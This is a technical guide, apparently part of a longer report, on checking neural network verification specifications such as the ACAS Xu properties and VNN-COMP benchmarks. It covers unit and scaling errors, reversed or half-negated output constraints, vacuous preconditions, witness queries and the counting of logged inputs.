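VNN-COMP's procedures mainly compare verifiers, so they may miss scaling errors in the specifications. Such errors should still be more likely to be found there than elsewhere, because the benchmarks are public and several teams run each one.

The review has become more formal. In 2021, each team could propose one benchmark, and the organisers settled contradictory verdicts by majority vote (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). From 2022, people without a verifier in the competition could also propose benchmarks, and contradictory verdicts were settled by a working counterexample instead of a vote. Participants now discuss proposals in a public GitHub thread for about three months.

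Verifier teams then vote on the benchmarks. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and a second track if it gets at least one vote. Every benchmark received at least one vote in both 2024 and 2025. For 2026, VNN-COMP kept the vote and named two benchmark chairs.

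The rules for these years don't require anyone to check a property against the requirement it is meant to express. The teams that vote on a benchmark will run their verifiers on it, so they have more reason to care whether it is interesting and feasible than whether a limit should have been in feet. The scoring doesn't reveal a limit that is far too loose either, because sound verifiers don't give conflicting results on it.

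The main text of the 2023 and 2025 reports doesn't describe any property that was corrected or withdrawn because of its scale, units or bounds. Neither report counts such errors, so we can't tell from them how common the errors are. This isn't evidence that the benchmarks are free of them, because a proposer can fix a mistake during the GitHub discussion without anyone mentioning it in the report.

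The closest case in the 2023 report is a fault in a verifier, NeuralSAT. A footnote attributes all 35 of its penalties to constraints it misread in nn4sys, a database benchmark, but the detailed results list none for nn4sys and 35 for traffic signs. Readers can't tell from the report which is right, or whether the specification files contributed to the penalties.

Assessors should also be careful about borrowing limits from benchmarks, even correct ones. Müller and colleagues include a set of image networks whose proposers chose a perturbation of 1/255 "to ensure the appropriate level of difficulty". The proposers of the power-grid benchmark adjusted both the perturbation and the permitted violation based on how easily a standard attack found a counterexample. These limits suit a competition, but they aren't based on what a camera or a power grid has to withstand.

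### Checking every number

The most useful record is a table with one row for each constant in the file, giving its real-world value and unit. For property 1 it would look like this:

| Constant in the file | Real-world value | Unit | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 ≥ 0.6 | 55,947.691 | feet | 9.2 nautical miles |
| X3 ≥ 0.45 | 1,145 | feet per second | 678 knots |
| X4 ≤ −0.45 | 60 | feet per second | 36 knots |
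| Y0 ≥ 3.991 | 1,500 | points of score | scores in the system's logs |

A units column can be wrong, as the comments in the tutorial are, so the last column gives each quantity in a unit that the engineers use in their own work. A pilot will know whether nine nautical miles counts as distant but may not know whether 55,947.691 feet does. The unit should also be specific. In the segmentation benchmark, the entry should be "pixels that agree with the model-produced mask" rather than "correct pixels", because the network compares its prediction with a mask that a model produced.

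Next, the reviewer looks at the size of each number. Confusing degrees with radians changes a value by a factor of 57, a pixel scaling error changes it by 255, and a scaling error in an ACAS Xu score changes it by about 374. These errors are easy to see once the values are back in real-world units. Confusing feet with metres changes a value by a factor of only 3.3, and confusing knots with feet per second changes it by 1.7. Both the right and wrong values can then look reasonable, so the reviewer has to rely on the cross-check.

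Reviewers can also tell from the size of a number that a correct proof is of little use. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark on indoor robots in which the camera moves by, for example, 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or turns by 0.00025 degrees. If the requirement concerns a camera on a moving robot, a proof for movements this small covers almost none of the requirement.

Finally, the reviewer runs logged inputs that satisfy the precondition through the network file, notes the highest and lowest value of each output, and compares these values with the output limits. For an upper limit such as the one in property 1, any output above it is a counterexample, and no verifier is needed. If the highest output is far below the limit, the reviewer should recheck the conversion before accepting the proof.

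The segmentation benchmark passes this test. The number of correct pixels can range from 0 to 1,457, and the proposers chose images on which the networks get about 1,440 right. A limit of 1,314 allows some change but rules out a serious failure. If the writer had entered the limit as a percentage, 90, the network could have got 94 percent of the pixels wrong and still passed.

For ACAS Xu, the comparison with logged scores would also show whether property 1 is loose. Even the correct limit of 1,500 is above the mean by nearly four times the "range". If "range" means the highest training score minus the lowest, no training score exceeded about 381, and the requirement is loose. If it means the standard deviation, a score of 1,500 is unusual but possible.

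Few aircraft fly at 36 knots or less, so real data may not contain many suitable inputs. In that case, the reviewer can add random inputs that satisfy the precondition. The proposer of TLL Verify Bench, a competition benchmark, samples network outputs in this way to place about half of the limits inside the output range and half outside. Sampling can miss the highest output, so it can't replace the proof. But a few thousand inputs are enough to show that a limit of 1500 is on the wrong scale.

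## Checking that output constraints point the right way

One reversed comparison can make the verifier prove the opposite of the requirement, even if every number in the specification is correct. This can happen when the writer negates the required output condition to describe a violation.

### Negating a property

The property "for every x: if P(x), then Q(f(x))" fails exactly when it has a counterexample:

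some x has P(x) and not Q(f(x)).

The verifier's query keeps the precondition P and negates only the output condition. If the writer negates P as well, the verifier searches everywhere except the region that the requirement covers.

The writer then has to express "not Q" without using "not". The grammar that Roy and colleagues define for VNN-LIB 2.0 has "and", "or" and six comparisons, but no negation. The writer therefore applies these rules until no "not" remains:

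| Condition | Its negation |
|---|---|
| A and B | (not A) or (not B) |
| A or B | (not A) and (not B) |
| a < b | a ≥ b |
| a ≤ b | a > b |

Both the connectives and the comparisons have to change. Many sign errors are negations that someone only half finished.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and returns ten scores, Y0 to Y9, and the highest score determines the answer. For an image of a 3, the requirement is that label 3 wins throughout some region around the image:

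Y3 > Y0 and Y3 > Y1 and … and Y3 > Y9.

There are nine comparisons, one for each other label. In the negation, "and" becomes "or" and each > becomes ≤. With the sides exchanged, the violation is that some other score reaches Y3:

```
(assert (or (>= Y0 Y3) (>= Y1 Y3) (>= Y2 Y3)
            (>= Y4 Y3) (>= Y5 Y3) (>= Y6 Y3)
            (>= Y7 Y3) (>= Y8 Y3) (>= Y9 Y3)))
```

In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, and property 3 requires that clear of conflict (COC) does not win when the intruder is approaching head-on. That means at least one other score is lower:

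Y0 > Y1 or Y0 > Y2 or Y0 > Y3 or Y0 > Y4.

Here the "or" becomes "and", so the violation takes four separate lines, which the verifier combines with "and":

```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

The connectives differ because the classifier must give a particular answer, while property 3 forbids one. ACAS Xu has both kinds of requirement. Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each require a particular advisory, so their violations need "or", like the classifier's. A writer who creates property 5 by copying the file for property 3 and changing only the variable numbers will get the connective wrong.

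The variable numbers need checking too. VNN-LIB counts from 0, so Y3 is the score for strong left, but VeriVITAL numbers the advisories from 1, so its output 3 is weak right. The original ACAS Xu paper lists the advisories in two different orders. This doesn't affect property 3, which concerns COC, because COC comes first in both lists. But property 5 concerns strong right, which is last in one list and third in the other.

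### What "unsat" proves after a mistake

The table below shows the correct constraint for property 3 and three faulty versions. Outputs are listed in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right. The network advises weak right for the good output, (2, 4, 1, 5, 3), and COC for the bad output, (1, 4, 2, 5, 3).

| Output constraint | Good output | Bad output | What "unsat" proves |
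|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: Y0 ≤ every other score | false | true | COC never has the lowest score |
| Not negated: Y0 > at least one other score | true | false | COC always has the lowest score, perhaps tied |
| "Or" for "and": Y0 ≤ at least one other score | true | true | COC always has the highest score |
| Highest for lowest: Y0 ≥ every other score | false | false | COC never has the highest score |

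If the writer forgets the negation for the digit classifier, "unsat" means that no input in the region, including the original image, gives label 3 a higher score than every other label.

Writing "or" for "and" makes property 3 much too strict. A proof would still support the requirement, because a COC score that is always the highest is never the lowest. But the verifier will almost certainly report a good output, such as the one in the table, as a violation.

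The reverse mistake, writing "and" instead of "or", gives false assurance. Suppose the classifier returns (0, 1, 0, 6, 0, 2, 0, 8, 1, 0) for a slightly altered 3, misclassifying it as a 7. The correct constraint is true because 8 ≥ 6. With "and", all nine other scores would have to reach 6, so the constraint is false and the verifier does not report the error. An "unsat" result then proves only that label 3 never has the lowest score. This mistake is easy to make by putting each of the nine comparisons on its own `assert` line, as is correct for property 3.

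With two-sided limits, the same mistake of writing "and" instead of "or" makes the query impossible to satisfy. If a cruise controller's suggested acceleration must stay between −3 and 1, the violation is Y0 < −3 or Y0 > 1. No number is both below −3 and above 1, so with "and" the answer is "unsat" for every network. The same mistake is possible in a specification by Alberti and colleagues, which allows the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125 in either direction.

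Property 7 needs both "and" and "or". It forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large, so a network violates it if strong left *or* strong right has the lowest score. Each of those two conditions is four comparisons joined by "and". If the writer also joins the two conditions with "and", the specification detects a violation only when both strong turns tie for the lowest score. A network that returned (5, 4, 3, 1, 2) for every input would always advise strong left and still pass.

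The Vehicle documentation points out that query formats often don't support "or". Without it, the classifier needs nine queries, and the property holds only if all nine return "unsat". An assessor who receives only eight "unsat" results has no proof.

### Reading the answer the wrong way round

A correct file can still lead to a wrong conclusion if someone misreads the verifier's answer. "Unsat" means the property is proved, but a reader who has the answers reversed will record it as a failure and accept the networks for which the verifier found a violation.

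The terms used to report results can also confuse reviewers. Alberti and colleagues mark a proved property as "satisfied", although the query behind it is unsatisfiable. The original ACAS Xu paper uses "property" in two senses. It compares solvers on eight "satisfiable properties", where SAT means the solver found an output of at least a given size, and then checks the ten aircraft properties, where SAT means the property fails. VeriVITAL avoids these words and returns 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe and 2 for unknown, but a script that treats any non-zero number as success will count "unknown" as a proof.

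This mistake is hardest to notice when the writer has also forgotten the negation. For property 3, the verifier then looks for a head-on encounter in which the network doesn't advise COC. Nearly any network has one, so the verifier returns "sat" and the reader records a pass. The two mistakes seem to cancel out because good networks pass as expected. But most bad networks pass too, because the result only shows that the property holds for one input, not for all of them.

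If a supposed proof comes with an input, that input is either a counterexample or an example of good behaviour, and neither proves the property.

### Lowest, highest and property 2

A text from the University of Pennsylvania describes ACAS Xu, which chooses the advisory with the lowest score, and within a few lines describes a robustness property in which the predicted class "remains the maximal score".

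Property 2 is easy to misread because it concerns the highest score, while the network advises the action with the lowest. It requires that the COC score is never maximal when the intruder is distant and much slower, which means that COC is never the *worst* advisory. Someone used to classifiers will read it as "the network never advises COC". The correct constraint has four comparisons of the form Y0 ≥ Y1. The misreading reverses them to Y0 ≤ Y1 and so on, which are the output constraints of property 3.

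With the wrong comparisons in property 2, a sensible network will probably fail, because COC is often the right advice for a distant intruder. Only a network that orders a turn in every such encounter would pass. The same mistake is more dangerous in property 3, because "unsat" then proves only that COC is never the worst advice in a head-on encounter. A network that always returned the bad output (1, 4, 2, 5, 3) would pass. It is safer to write "best advisory" and "worst advisory" in the requirement and use "minimal" and "maximal" only in the formula.

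The results for property 2 look like a sign error even when the file is correct. When MathWorks ran it on all 45 networks, the property held on 4, failed on 39, and timed out on 2. An assessor can check for a sign error by ranking the scores of one counterexample. If COC has the highest score, the comparison points the right way and the network violates property 2. The results also fit the networks' known tendency to repeat their previous advisory, because the previous advisory was COC for all 4 networks that passed.

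Ranking the scores also helps detect faulty tools. Alberti and colleagues found that Marabou's Python interface reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, although none should exist. If a reviewer runs the reported input through the network and it doesn't produce a forbidden output, reversing the comparison is the wrong fix.

Changing the network can introduce the same confusion. MathWorks multiplies the outputs by −1, so the best advisory has the highest score. Property 3 must then require that COC never has the highest score, and property 2 that it never has the lowest. In property 1, "at most 1,500" becomes "at least −1,500". Running the standard file for property 3 on such a network can prove only that COC is never the worst advisory. MathWorks also changes one of α,β-CROWN's settings from "max" to "min" to match, so an assessor should also check the sign convention in the verifier's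 configuration.

### Strict comparisons and ties

The negation of "less than" is "at least", which includes equality, but the negation of "at most" is "greater than", which doesn't. In the paper by Alberti and colleagues, a score therefore violates the formula for property 1 if it is at least 1,500, but violates the version in the code listing only if it is above 1,500. A score of exactly 1,500 is a counterexample to the formula but not to the listing. This difference has no practical importance for an aircraft, but two reviewers could disagree about such a case without either having made a mistake.

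Ties between scores matter more. If the network returns (2, 2, 3, 4, 5), COC and weak left tie for the lowest score. Software often resolves a tie by taking the first entry, which here is COC. This output counts as a violation under the constraint Y0 ≤ Y1 but not under Y0 < Y1.

An extreme case is a broken network that returns (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for every input. With strict comparisons, COC is never below the other scores, so the verifier returns "unsat" and the network passes property 3. The software then picks the first of the five equal scores and advises COC in every head-on encounter. Using ≤ in the output constraint makes the network fail the property, but it occasionally raises a false alarm when the software would have resolved a tie safely.

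Published examples differ in how they treat ties. A Vehicle specification that Cordeiro and colleagues reproduce requires the chosen label's score to be strictly greater than the others, so a tie violates it. In one of CAISAR's examples, the required label only has to score at least as high as the others, so a network that gives every label the same score satisfies the specification. An assessor who compares "robustness" results from Vehicle and CAISAR should first check that the specifications treat ties the same way.

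### Two readings of the same file

Sources disagree about whether the output part of a VNN-LIB file describes wanted or forbidden behaviour. Roy and colleagues formally define the existence reading, under which "unsat" for the output line `(assert (<= Y0 Y1))` proves that the first output is always greater than the second.

Alberti and colleagues instead write a VNN-LIB specification as a statement that, for every input within the input bounds, the output "should be" within the output bounds. Under this reading, the same line means the opposite, that the first output must never exceed the second.

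Property 3 shows why the existence reading is right for the competition's files. The wanted behaviour is that at least one score is lower than COC's. Expressing this requires "or", but Alberti and colleagues' formula joins output conditions only with "and". The formula can express the violation as four comparisons, which are the ones in the file. If these were read as the wanted behaviour, the network would have to advise COC in every head-on encounter.

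The universal formula may be meant to show the property before negation. CAISAR appears to handle property 3 correctly, since the verifier nnenum proves it when run through the platform. The risk is to someone who learns the format from the formula and then writes a file by hand.

The competition's terminology can mislead in the same way. Kaulen and colleagues call the two parts of a property specification its "pre- and post-condition". In ordinary programming, a postcondition describes what a program should achieve, but in the competition's files the output constraints define a counterexample.

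### Sign errors in published sources

The clearest published example is in VeriVITAL's tutorial. It explains the output constraint y1 <= y2 to mean that the score for advisory 1 "must not exceed" the score for advisory 2, and says that such constraints define the safety property. Under that reading, the file for property 3 would require COC to be the best advisory. Yet the tutorial correctly describes property 3 in words a few paragraphs later. Readers who follow its closing advice to write specifications for their own networks could easily leave out the negation.

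The tutorial also says COC can't win if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible scores of all the others. This is true, but being above one of them is enough. Someone who used the tutorial's condition as the test for property 3 would make the "or" for "and" mistake and reject safe networks.

MathWorks's check of property 1 adds a layer with two outputs to the network, but its text and code put those outputs in opposite orders. One output is always zero, and the other is 1,500 plus the COC score, which has already been multiplied by −1. The property holds if the latter is always larger. In the text, zero comes first and the network should predict "the second channel", but in the code, zero comes second. Anyone who combined the text's instruction with the code's order would require every original COC score to be above 1,500. MathWorks reports that all 45 networks pass, which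 suggests that its own program checks for the right output.

An input bound in the MathWorks table also seems to have lost a minus sign. For property 8, the table gives the angle to the intruder as −π to 3π/4, but the original upper limit is −3π/4, so the table's range covers 315 degrees instead of 45.

These mistakes are all in explanations and tables. It is harder to find a confirmed case of a competition benchmark with an inverted output constraint, perhaps because such errors are rare, or because a writer who gets an unexpected "sat" corrects the file before publishing it.

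### Checking the constraint by hand

A reviewer can catch most of these mistakes without a verifier by evaluating the output constraint on two outputs, one known to be good and one known to be bad. The constraint should be false for the good output and true for the bad one.

The assessor should begin with the deployed software, which determines whether the lowest or highest score wins and what order the scores come in. The next step is to write down the two lists of scores and the decision that each produces, before looking at the file. Otherwise it is tempting to choose scores that agree with it. For property 3, the good and bad outputs from the earlier table give these results:

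| Line in the file | Good output (2, 4, 1, 5, 3) | Bad output (1, 4, 2, 5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Y0 ≤ Y1 | 2 ≤ 4, true | 1 ≤ 4, true |
| Y0 ≤ Y2 | 2 ≤ 1, false | 1 ≤ 2, true |
| Y0 ≤ Y3 | 2 ≤ 5, true | 1 ≤ 5, true |
| Y0 ≤ Y4 | 2 ≤ 3, true | 1 ≤ 3, true |
| All four joined by "and" | false | true |

The good output should be only just good, and the bad output should be only just bad. With (5, 4, 1, 3, 2) as the good output, COC has the highest score and all four comparisons are false, so the constraint would be false whether the file joined them with "and" or "or", and the assessor would miss the mistake. For the digit classifier, the bad output should have just one score above label 3's. If all nine were above it, "and" and "or" would again give the same result.

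One pair of outputs won't reveal every missing comparison. If the classifier's file omits `(>= Y7 Y3)`, the verifier misses a 3 misread as a 7 unless another label's score is also at least as high as label 3's. To catch any such omission, a reviewer needs nine bad outputs, each with a different wrong label scoring highest. Property 3 needs four good outputs, each with a different advisory scoring just below COC. If one of its comparisons is missing, the constraint will be true for one of these good outputs and cause a false alarm.

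Finally, the assessor should test tied scores, such as (1, 1, 2, 3, 4) for property 3. If the deployed software would advise COC for these scores, the constraint must be true.

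## Checking that the precondition describes real inputs

If no input satisfies the precondition, the output constraint has no effect on the verdict, even if it is correct. The verifier returns "unsat" for every network, including one that always gives the worst possible advice.

### Why an impossible precondition always passes

A property fails only if some input satisfies the precondition but violates the output condition. If no input satisfies the precondition, the property is vacuously true, meaning it holds for any network and any output condition. The statement "every aircraft in the hangar is red" is true of an empty hangar for the same reason.

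If two input limits contradict each other, the query is unsatisfiable whatever the network computes, and the verifier returns the same one-word answer as it would for a real proof. The type system that Roy and colleagues define for VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't catch the contradiction, because it checks each comparison separately.

A verifier often answers quickly when the precondition contradicts itself. Reluplex, for example, keeps a trial value for every variable and adjusts these values until they all lie within their limits. If a variable is outside its limits and adjusting the other variables cannot correct it, the Failure rule ends that line of search with "unsat". An input that must be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5 has no acceptable value, so the search can end without the case-by-case analysis that makes networks slow to verify.

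A fast answer is a reason to check the precondition, but it doesn't prove that the precondition is empty, because small regions are quick to verify even when they contain real inputs. In one robustness test in *Reluplex*, the verifier took four hours to prove that an ACAS Xu network gave the same advice for every input within 0.1 of a chosen point, and six seconds to prove it for every input within 0.01.

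### Empty, sliver and unused preconditions

A precondition can describe too few real inputs in three ways:

- It is empty if no input satisfies it. Only then is the property vacuous in the strict sense.
- It is a sliver if the only inputs that satisfy it form a single point or a very thin region.
- It is unused if many inputs satisfy it, but none of them occurs in operation.

Property 4 of ACAS Xu concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship, and its formal definition fixes the intruder's heading ψ at exactly 0. The precondition therefore excludes an intruder whose heading differs from the ownship's by a thousandth of a radian. A proof of the property covers infinitely many inputs, but the region containing them has zero width in one of its five dimensions.

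Property 1 may never apply to a real encounter, because it covers only ownship speeds of 1,145 feet per second or more, which is 678 knots and slightly above the speed of sound at sea level. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed range in the ACAS Xu standard as 0 to 600 knots, or up to about 1,013 feet per second. Properties 1 and 2 have the same precondition, and no encounter in that range meets it. Within that range, property 3 applies only to ownship speeds from 980 to 1,013 feet per second and intruder speeds from 960 to 1,013 feet per second, about 3 percent of the speed combinations it was written for.

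An assessor whose aircraft must stay within the standard can't use a proof of property 1 as evidence about any encounter the aircraft will have. This doesn't show that the properties were a mistake when they were published, because the standard dates from 2020, three years later, and the early networks accept speeds up to 1,200 feet per second.

### How a precondition becomes empty

Each row of this table contains two conditions that no input can satisfy together:

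| Cause | Property | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the wrong order | 9 | θ ≥ −0.14 and θ ≤ −0.4 |
| Real-world and network values mixed | 1 | X0 ≥ 55947.691 and X0 ≤ 0.67986 |
| Condition on the wrong variable | 1 | X3 ≥ 0.45 and X3 ≤ −0.45 |
| "And" written for "or" | 6 | θ ≥ 0.7 and θ ≤ −0.7 |
| Validity limit contradicts the property | 1 | v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_own ≤ 1,013 |

Limits are easy to reverse when they are negative. Property 9 concerns an intruder between 0.14 and 0.4 radians to the right, and angles to the right are negative. A writer who negates both numbers without swapping them gets a lower limit of -0.14, which is above the upper limit of -0.4.

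The mixed limits can arise when a person types the property's own limit and a script adds the outer end of the permitted range. Mixing the two scales on an upper limit instead makes the property too broad, which tends to cause a false alarm. For example, if the writer leaves the intruder's speed limit as 60 and the script supplies the lower end of −0.5, the interval runs from −0.5 to 60 and includes every permitted speed. But if the distance limit in the same file is also unconverted, the precondition is still empty, because it can't be met if even one input has no possible value.

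A single mistyped digit can cause the wrong-variable error. Property 1 needs X3 ≥ 0.45 for a fast ownship and X4 ≤ −0.45 for a slow intruder, and typing X3 twice puts both conditions on the ownship.

Property 6 covers intruders on either side, so its precondition contains an "or": the angle is at least 0.7 radians or at most −0.7. If a writer gives each side its own `assert` line, the precondition requires the intruder to be on both sides at once.

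Contradictions between a precondition and the network's validity limits are harder to spot because different people may have written the two. Some preconditions need such limits because they are otherwise unbounded, as *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) points out for property 2. If someone later narrows the network's accepted input range, for instance to match the standard's 600 knots, no input will satisfy property 1's precondition, even though nobody has edited that property.

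Reusing a property on a related system has the same risk. HCAS is a simplified open-source version of the horizontal collision-avoidance logic. Christensen and colleagues describe it as having a fixed speed of 200 feet per second for both aircraft and a maximum distance of 56,000 feet. No HCAS input meets the original speed limits in property 1. If a writer removes those limits because the speeds are constant, the property covers only distances from 55,947.691 to 56,000 feet, a range of about 52 feet.

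Rounding can reduce a narrow input range to a single value. The distances in property 3, 1,500 to 1,800 feet, become −0.3035 to −0.2986 when normalized for the network. A script that prints two decimal places writes −0.30 for both, so the property then covers only a distance of about 1,713 feet.

A precondition that fixes an input at a single value may match no input the deployed network can receive. Alberti and colleagues note that CAISAR's specifications use double precision, whereas the ACAS Xu networks calculate in single precision. Single precision can't represent 0.1 exactly, and the nearest value is about 0.1000000015. If a specification fixes an input at 0.1 and the verifier treats that number as exact, the proof is about an input the network can never receive. Property 4 doesn't have this problem because both formats can represent 0.

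### Two published listings

The small VNN-LIB file shown earlier, which fixes its inputs at zero, comes from the VNN-LIB 2.0 paper by Roy and colleagues. The paper's version has dots in place of most of the input lines. If the omitted lines follow the same pattern, the precondition allows only one input, with all ten values at zero. Running the network once on that input would then be enough to check whether the first output is at most the second, which is all the query covers.

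This example illustrates syntax and is not a benchmark, so no safety case depends on it. The upper limits may have been meant to be 1.0, because a later example in the paper limits an input to between 0.0 and 1.0. That later example has the opposite problem, because it leaves the other nine of its ten inputs unbounded. A reader who copies either example for a real network should replace the limits first.

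*The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of a valid ACAS Xu input and combines it with the conditions of each property. It presents such definitions as a way to "ensure soundness of specifications". The tutorial includes property 3 but leaves property 1 as an exercise, so the limits for property 1 below come from the original ACAS Xu paper.

| Input | Valid in the tutorial | Remaining for property 1 | Remaining for property 3 |
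|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 60,261 | 55,947.691 to 60,261 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to intruder | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | 3.10 to 3.141592 |
| Ownship speed | 0 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 |

Each interval's lower bound is below its upper bound, so neither precondition is empty. For example, an input with a distance of 1,650, an angle of 0, a heading of 3.12 and two speeds of 1,000 satisfies the precondition of property 3. The tutorial's listing passes this check even though its maximum distance is slightly wrong.

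The specification would fail this check if someone converted the valid-input limits to metres, to match the listing's mistaken comments, but left the properties unchanged. The maximum distance would fall to 18,367 and the maximum speed to 366, while property 1 requires a distance of at least 55,947.691 and property 3 requires speeds of at least 960. No valid input could then meet either precondition, so both properties would hold for every network.

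### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers studied this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. In model checking, a program explores the states a circuit design can reach to check whether the design obeys a rule, such as "every request eventually receives a grant". A design in which no request ever occurs obeys that rule, even if its grant logic is broken.

In 1997, Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the circuit's surroundings. The figure comes from one laboratory's hardware work, so it can't be used as an error rate for neural network specifications, but it shows that specialists with good tools often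 made this mistake.

Kupferman and Vardi later extended vacuity detection to more expressive specification languages. In this line of research, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula has no effect on whether the system satisfies it. One can test a part by replacing it and checking the formula again. For a property of the form "if P, then Q", the most demanding replacement for Q is a condition that is always false. If the property still holds, no input satisfies P.

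This definition also includes harmless cases. Suppose the COC score stays below 1,500 for every distant intruder, fast or slow. The speed condition in property 1 then has no effect, so the proof counts as vacuous in that part, but only because the network meets a stronger requirement. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users don't consider every vacuity found in practice a problem. The paper is about antecedent failure, the narrower case in which the "if" part is never true. This is also the case that matters most to someone assessing a neural network.

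Replacing parts of a formula is useful beyond the precondition. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats such replacements as mutations and uses them to judge the quality of a specification. This is similar to the specification mutation described in the next section.

Detecting an empty precondition is usually easier for a network than for a circuit. Whether a request ever occurs depends on the circuit, so the model checker has to explore the design. A network's precondition normally concerns only its inputs, so an assessor can test it without the network. However, VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows conditions on values inside the network, and the way the network works makes some of those impossible. For example, many networks replace every negative intermediate value with zero, so no input can satisfy a condition that requires one of the resulting values to be −0.1.

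### Asking for a witness

A witness is a concrete input that satisfies the precondition. To find one, the assessor copies the VNN-LIB file, deletes the output constraint and runs the verifier on what remains. This is the same replacement as before, because negating an always-false condition gives an always-true one, which restricts nothing. Here "sat" is the good answer, and "unsat" means that the original proof was vacuous. If a verifier refuses a file without an output constraint, the assessor can add one that every output satisfies:

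```
(assert (or (<= Y0 Y1) (>= Y0 Y1)))
```

For ACAS Xu, the assessor can also check by hand whether the precondition is empty. A file may limit the same input on several lines, so the assessor first finds the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each of the five inputs. The precondition is empty if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit for any input.

The hand check isn't enough when a condition links two inputs. Suppose a writer expresses "significantly slower" as a speed difference of at least 1,150 feet per second, with an ownship speed of at most 1,200 and an intruder speed of at least 100. Each interval is fine on its own, but the largest possible difference is 1,100. A witness query detects that no input satisfies the precondition.

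A precondition with an "or" needs one witness for each alternative. If the writer of property 6 specifies the left side correctly but reverses the limits for the right side, a single query returns an intruder on the left and does not reveal the error.

Sometimes a witness already exists, because any genuine counterexample satisfies the precondition. A property that fails on one network therefore can't be vacuous on the others, provided they all use the same input limits. Property 3 fails on three of the 45 networks, and those counterexamples are witnesses for the proofs on the other 42. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, so it has no counterexamples, but it has the same precondition as property 2, which fails on most of them. Any counterexample to property 2 is therefore a witness for property 1, if the two files have the same input limits.

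The assessor should convert the witness to real-world values and show it to an engineer. It may not be a typical encounter, because verifiers often return inputs at the edge of the region. For property 3, the Vehicle tutorial reports an input with both speeds at their lower limits, 980 and 960, and a distance of 1,799.99 feet, just below the upper limit. It also helps to check that an encounter the requirement plainly covers, such as an exactly head-on approach at 1,650 feet, satisfies every condition in the file.

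To detect an unused precondition, the assessor can add the system's operating limits to the witness query. With the standard's maximum of 600 knots, the ownship speed in network values is at most 0.33. Property 1 requires a speed of at least 0.45, so the query returns "unsat".

### Measuring the region

A witness shows that the region isn't empty but says nothing about its size. The assessor can measure the size by dividing the width of each interval by the width of the input's permitted range. The results for five of the ACAS Xu properties, using the limits in *Reluplex*, are:

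| Property | Distance | Angle | Heading | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0% | 18% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 80% | 78% | 0.08% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 41% | 39% | 0.16% | 27% | 50% |

The assessor is looking for an input that the file restricts much more than the requirement does. A small percentage alone isn't an error. Property 3, for example, should be narrow because it describes a specific encounter.

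The written descriptions of properties 6 and 10 require the network to advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away, and they don't mention the intruder's heading. The formal definitions cover only a narrow window of headings, 0.005 radians (0.29 degrees) wide for property 6 and 0.01 radians (0.57 degrees) wide for property 10, in which the intruder flies almost exactly opposite to the ownship. A proof of property 6 therefore leaves out more than 99.9 percent of the headings that its description seems to include. The authors may have chosen such narrow windows for a reason, such as keeping the verifier's running time down, but an assessor who reads only the description will greatly overestimate what the proof covers.

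Multiplying the percentages in a row gives the region's share of all permitted inputs, which is about one in 5,000 for property 1 and about one in 40 million for property 3. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to search for witnesses. Even 1.5 million uniformly random inputs would probably all miss property 3's region.

### Counting logged inputs

The last check uses inputs recorded from the running system or from realistic simulations. The assessor converts them to the scale used in the file and counts how many satisfy the precondition. Inputs recorded a second apart in one encounter are nearly identical, so it is better to count encounters than individual inputs.

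If no logged encounter satisfies the whole precondition, the next step is to count how many satisfy each condition separately. Suppose that, out of 100,000 logged encounters, 2,000 include a distance above 55,948 feet and 300 include an intruder at 60 feet per second or less, but none includes an ownship at 1,145 feet per second or more. Property 1 then never applies because the ownship speed condition is never met, and further logs from the same aircraft are unlikely to change that. If each condition is met in some encounters but all three are never met together, the combination may just be rare. When none of n independent encounters satisfies a precondition, the precondition's true frequency is probably below 3/n (with 95 percent confidence), which here is 3 in 100,000.

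A requirement may exist to cover a rare encounter. Fast head-on approaches at 1,500 feet should be rare, so a low count for property 3 is not a reason to drop it. In such cases, simulation can supply more examples, and the engineers who wrote the requirement have to decide whether the encounter could happen.

An engineer can also mark the logged encounters that the requirement describes in words, without looking at the file, and the assessor can then count how many satisfy the precondition. For property 3, about half of the nearly head-on encounters would fail the precondition because their heading is close to −π instead of π. For property 4, almost every encounter with a slower aircraft ahead would fail because its recorded heading is hardly ever exactly 0.

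## Testing a specification before relying on a proof

Recomputing bounds, evaluating output constraints and asking for a witness each catch one kind of mistake. An assessor can also test a specification as a whole, much as programmers test code, by trying it on cases where the right answer is already known. Five tests are useful:

| Test | Cost | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Some of a domain expert's time, but no verifier runs | Wrong limits or units, reversed constraints, missing cases |
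| Substitute networks | A few very short verifier runs | Reversed constraints, empty preconditions, misread verdicts |
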